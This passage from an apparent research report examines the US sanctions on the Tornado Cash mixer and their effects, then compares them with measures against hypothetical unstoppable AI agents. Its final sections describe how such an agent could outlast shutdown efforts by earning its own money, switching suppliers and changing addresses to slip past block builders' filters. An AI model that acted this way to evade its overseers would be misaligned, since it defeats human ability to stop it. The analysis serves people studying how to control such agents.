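Wahrstätter and colleagues describe it as debatable whether the law required builders to exclude anything, and large US companies answered the question differently. Moneyness' *The long arm of OFAC and its reach into the Ethereum network* (2023) reports that Coinbase, the biggest US exchange, validated 686 transactions linked to Tornado Cash in two weeks of late 2023. The change in August 2023 suggests that many builders were waiting for a court to settle the matter. Some may have relaxed their policy afterwards, since Liu and colleagues found that only three of the 11 largest block producers consistently excluded the mixer throughout the sanctions.

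Those who kept processing Tornado Cash transactions don't seem to have done it for money. Blocks containing these transactions paid proposers 15% to 23% less in fees, according to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The two largest proposers accepted such blocks throughout, probably because they believed Ethereum should be open to everyone.

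The opponents could have taken a much stronger measure than leaving the transactions out of their own blocks, by refusing to build on any block that contained them. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that if more than half of the validators, the computers that check blocks, reject a user in this way, no blockchain of this type can guarantee that user access. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that anyone tried this. Doing so would have risked splitting Ethereum in two, and few people would accept that risk to stop one mixer, let alone one agent.

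### How far use fell

Four studies used the public ledger to compare activity before and after the sanctions. Their figures differ because they chose different periods and counted different things:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wahrstätter and colleagues | Deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum in July and October 2022 | Down 90%, from 16,347 to 1,630 |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly deposits in the ether pools, January 2020 to December 2023 | Down 74%, from 1,184 to 307 |
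| Liu and colleagues | Ether pools in the 966 days before the sanctions and the 957 days they lasted | Value deposited down 71%, depositing addresses down 77%, from 39,397 to 9,175 |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon | Down more than 90% within a month on each |

None of the four studies could compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that wasn't sanctioned, so part of the long-term decline in use may have had other causes. But use fell abruptly on three blockchains in the week the sanctions were announced, which is hard to explain any other way.

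The refusals came almost together, so it is harder to say which mattered most. The delay in entering blocks can't have driven away many people, since it was only seconds. Wahrstätter and colleagues think the loss of the website is a reasonable explanation, because most users may have been unable to use the contracts without it. Fear of prosecution, and of an exchange rejecting their money, probably kept away others who could use the contracts without the website.

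Losing users also made the mixer worse for those who stayed, because a smaller pool offers less privacy. That also gives new users less reason to join. Studies disagree about how much the pools shrank. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their money within 18 months, while Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of 2023 all but the largest pool held more on average than before the sanctions. Figures from Liu and colleagues imply a 35% loss, from about 221,000 ether when the sanctions began to 144,000 when they ended. Whichever finding is right, the pools remained large enough to be useful.

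Thieves kept using Tornado Cash while it was under sanctions. Liu and colleagues examined 60 large thefts on Ethereum in which the thieves laundered the money during that period, and Tornado Cash was the main method in 47. On 8 August 2024, exactly two years after the sanctions began, one thief made 99.5% of the day's deposits by value. The sanctions therefore seem to have discouraged ordinary users more than the criminals they targeted, who were already breaking the law and had more to gain from hiding their money.

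Two other services help show how much the unchangeable contracts mattered. Blender.io, a Bitcoin mixer run as a business, came under US sanctions in May 2022, and Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions with it afterwards. But having an operator doesn't guarantee a shutdown. Average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russia-based exchange, more than doubled after its sanctions, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Garantex's operator could have closed it but was in a country that would not enforce US sanctions.

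### The sanctions end, but few users return

Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in August 2023, but on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. The sanctions law let the Treasury block the property of foreign people and organisations. The court decided that the unchangeable contracts were nobody's property, since no one could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The ruling did not protect contracts that somebody could still change. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list.

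Removing the sanctions did not bring users back, at least at first. Cristodaro and colleagues followed the mixer until 19 June 2025, three months after the removal, and found no clear recovery on any of the three blockchains. That is a short time, and people may still have worried about prosecution. Use was already growing before the appeals court ruled, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024), though some of that growth probably came from thieves.

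The developers also faced criminal charges, which did not depend only on the sanctions list. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. US prosecutors also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, whom they had not arrested as of August 2025.

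Neither conviction affected the pools, because the developers had no key that a court could order them to use. The cases could still discourage people from releasing similar software. Interviews by Hu and colleagues suggest that some developers of AI agents hope giving up control will free them from legal responsibility. But prosecutors charged Pertsev and Storm even though they had given up control of the pools years earlier.

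### What an agent would lose that a mixer did not

Allen and colleagues name both unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts as dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. The measures used against Tornado Cash would affect the two very differently. The mixer's contracts need only a working blockchain and a user willing to pay the transaction fee. They don't call a language model, rent a server or have to earn money, so the most effective refusals of service against an agent would not have affected them.

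The loss of customers alone could end an agent. The agent in the earlier example spends $15 a day, earns $20 and has $600 in savings. Brownworth and colleagues found that Tornado Cash's weekly transactions fell by 72%. If the agent's income fell that much, it would earn $5.60 a day and lose $9.40, and its savings would last 64 days unless it cut its costs. Tornado Cash was still running when the sanctions ended after 957 days.

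Tornado Cash's contracts couldn't replace the frozen USDC with another token or move to a new address when OFAC listed the old one. People did all the adapting, by finding other software, RPC providers and builders. An agent could try to do these things itself, and it could work out which supplier had refused it and why.

An agent that changed its address would be particularly hard to block. Block builders could exclude Tornado Cash accurately because its addresses were public and permanent, but they did not trace the money beyond those addresses. One of the strictest builders, rsync-builder, never included a direct transaction with the ether pools. It built 10.8% of the blocks Liu and colleagues studied, and also 10.8% of the blocks containing transactions from addresses whose entire balance came from Tornado Cash. Its filter evidently had no effect once the money had moved one step away.

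The mixer also had supporters that few agents could count on. Many people regard financial privacy as a right, and some builders and proposers kept processing its transactions for lower fees. Six users sued the Treasury and eventually won. An agent that sells articles or defrauds people would be unlikely to attract such loyalty, although a popular character such as Truth Terminal might.

A government would also need a good reason to use such a broad measure again. The Treasury acted against Tornado Cash after North Korean hackers sent it money from a theft of more than $600 million. That single listing led dozens of companies to act without anyone having to persuade each one. An agent that harmed only a few people would probably not justify a listing, so its victims would have to approach each provider separately.

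The Fifth Circuit's ruling would offer an agent only limited protection if the Treasury added it to the sanctions list. An unchangeable contract might count as nobody's property, but an agent runs on a hosting company's server, has accounts under other companies' terms and keeps money in a wallet that its key controls. A court could treat all of these as property even if it could not decide who owned the agent.
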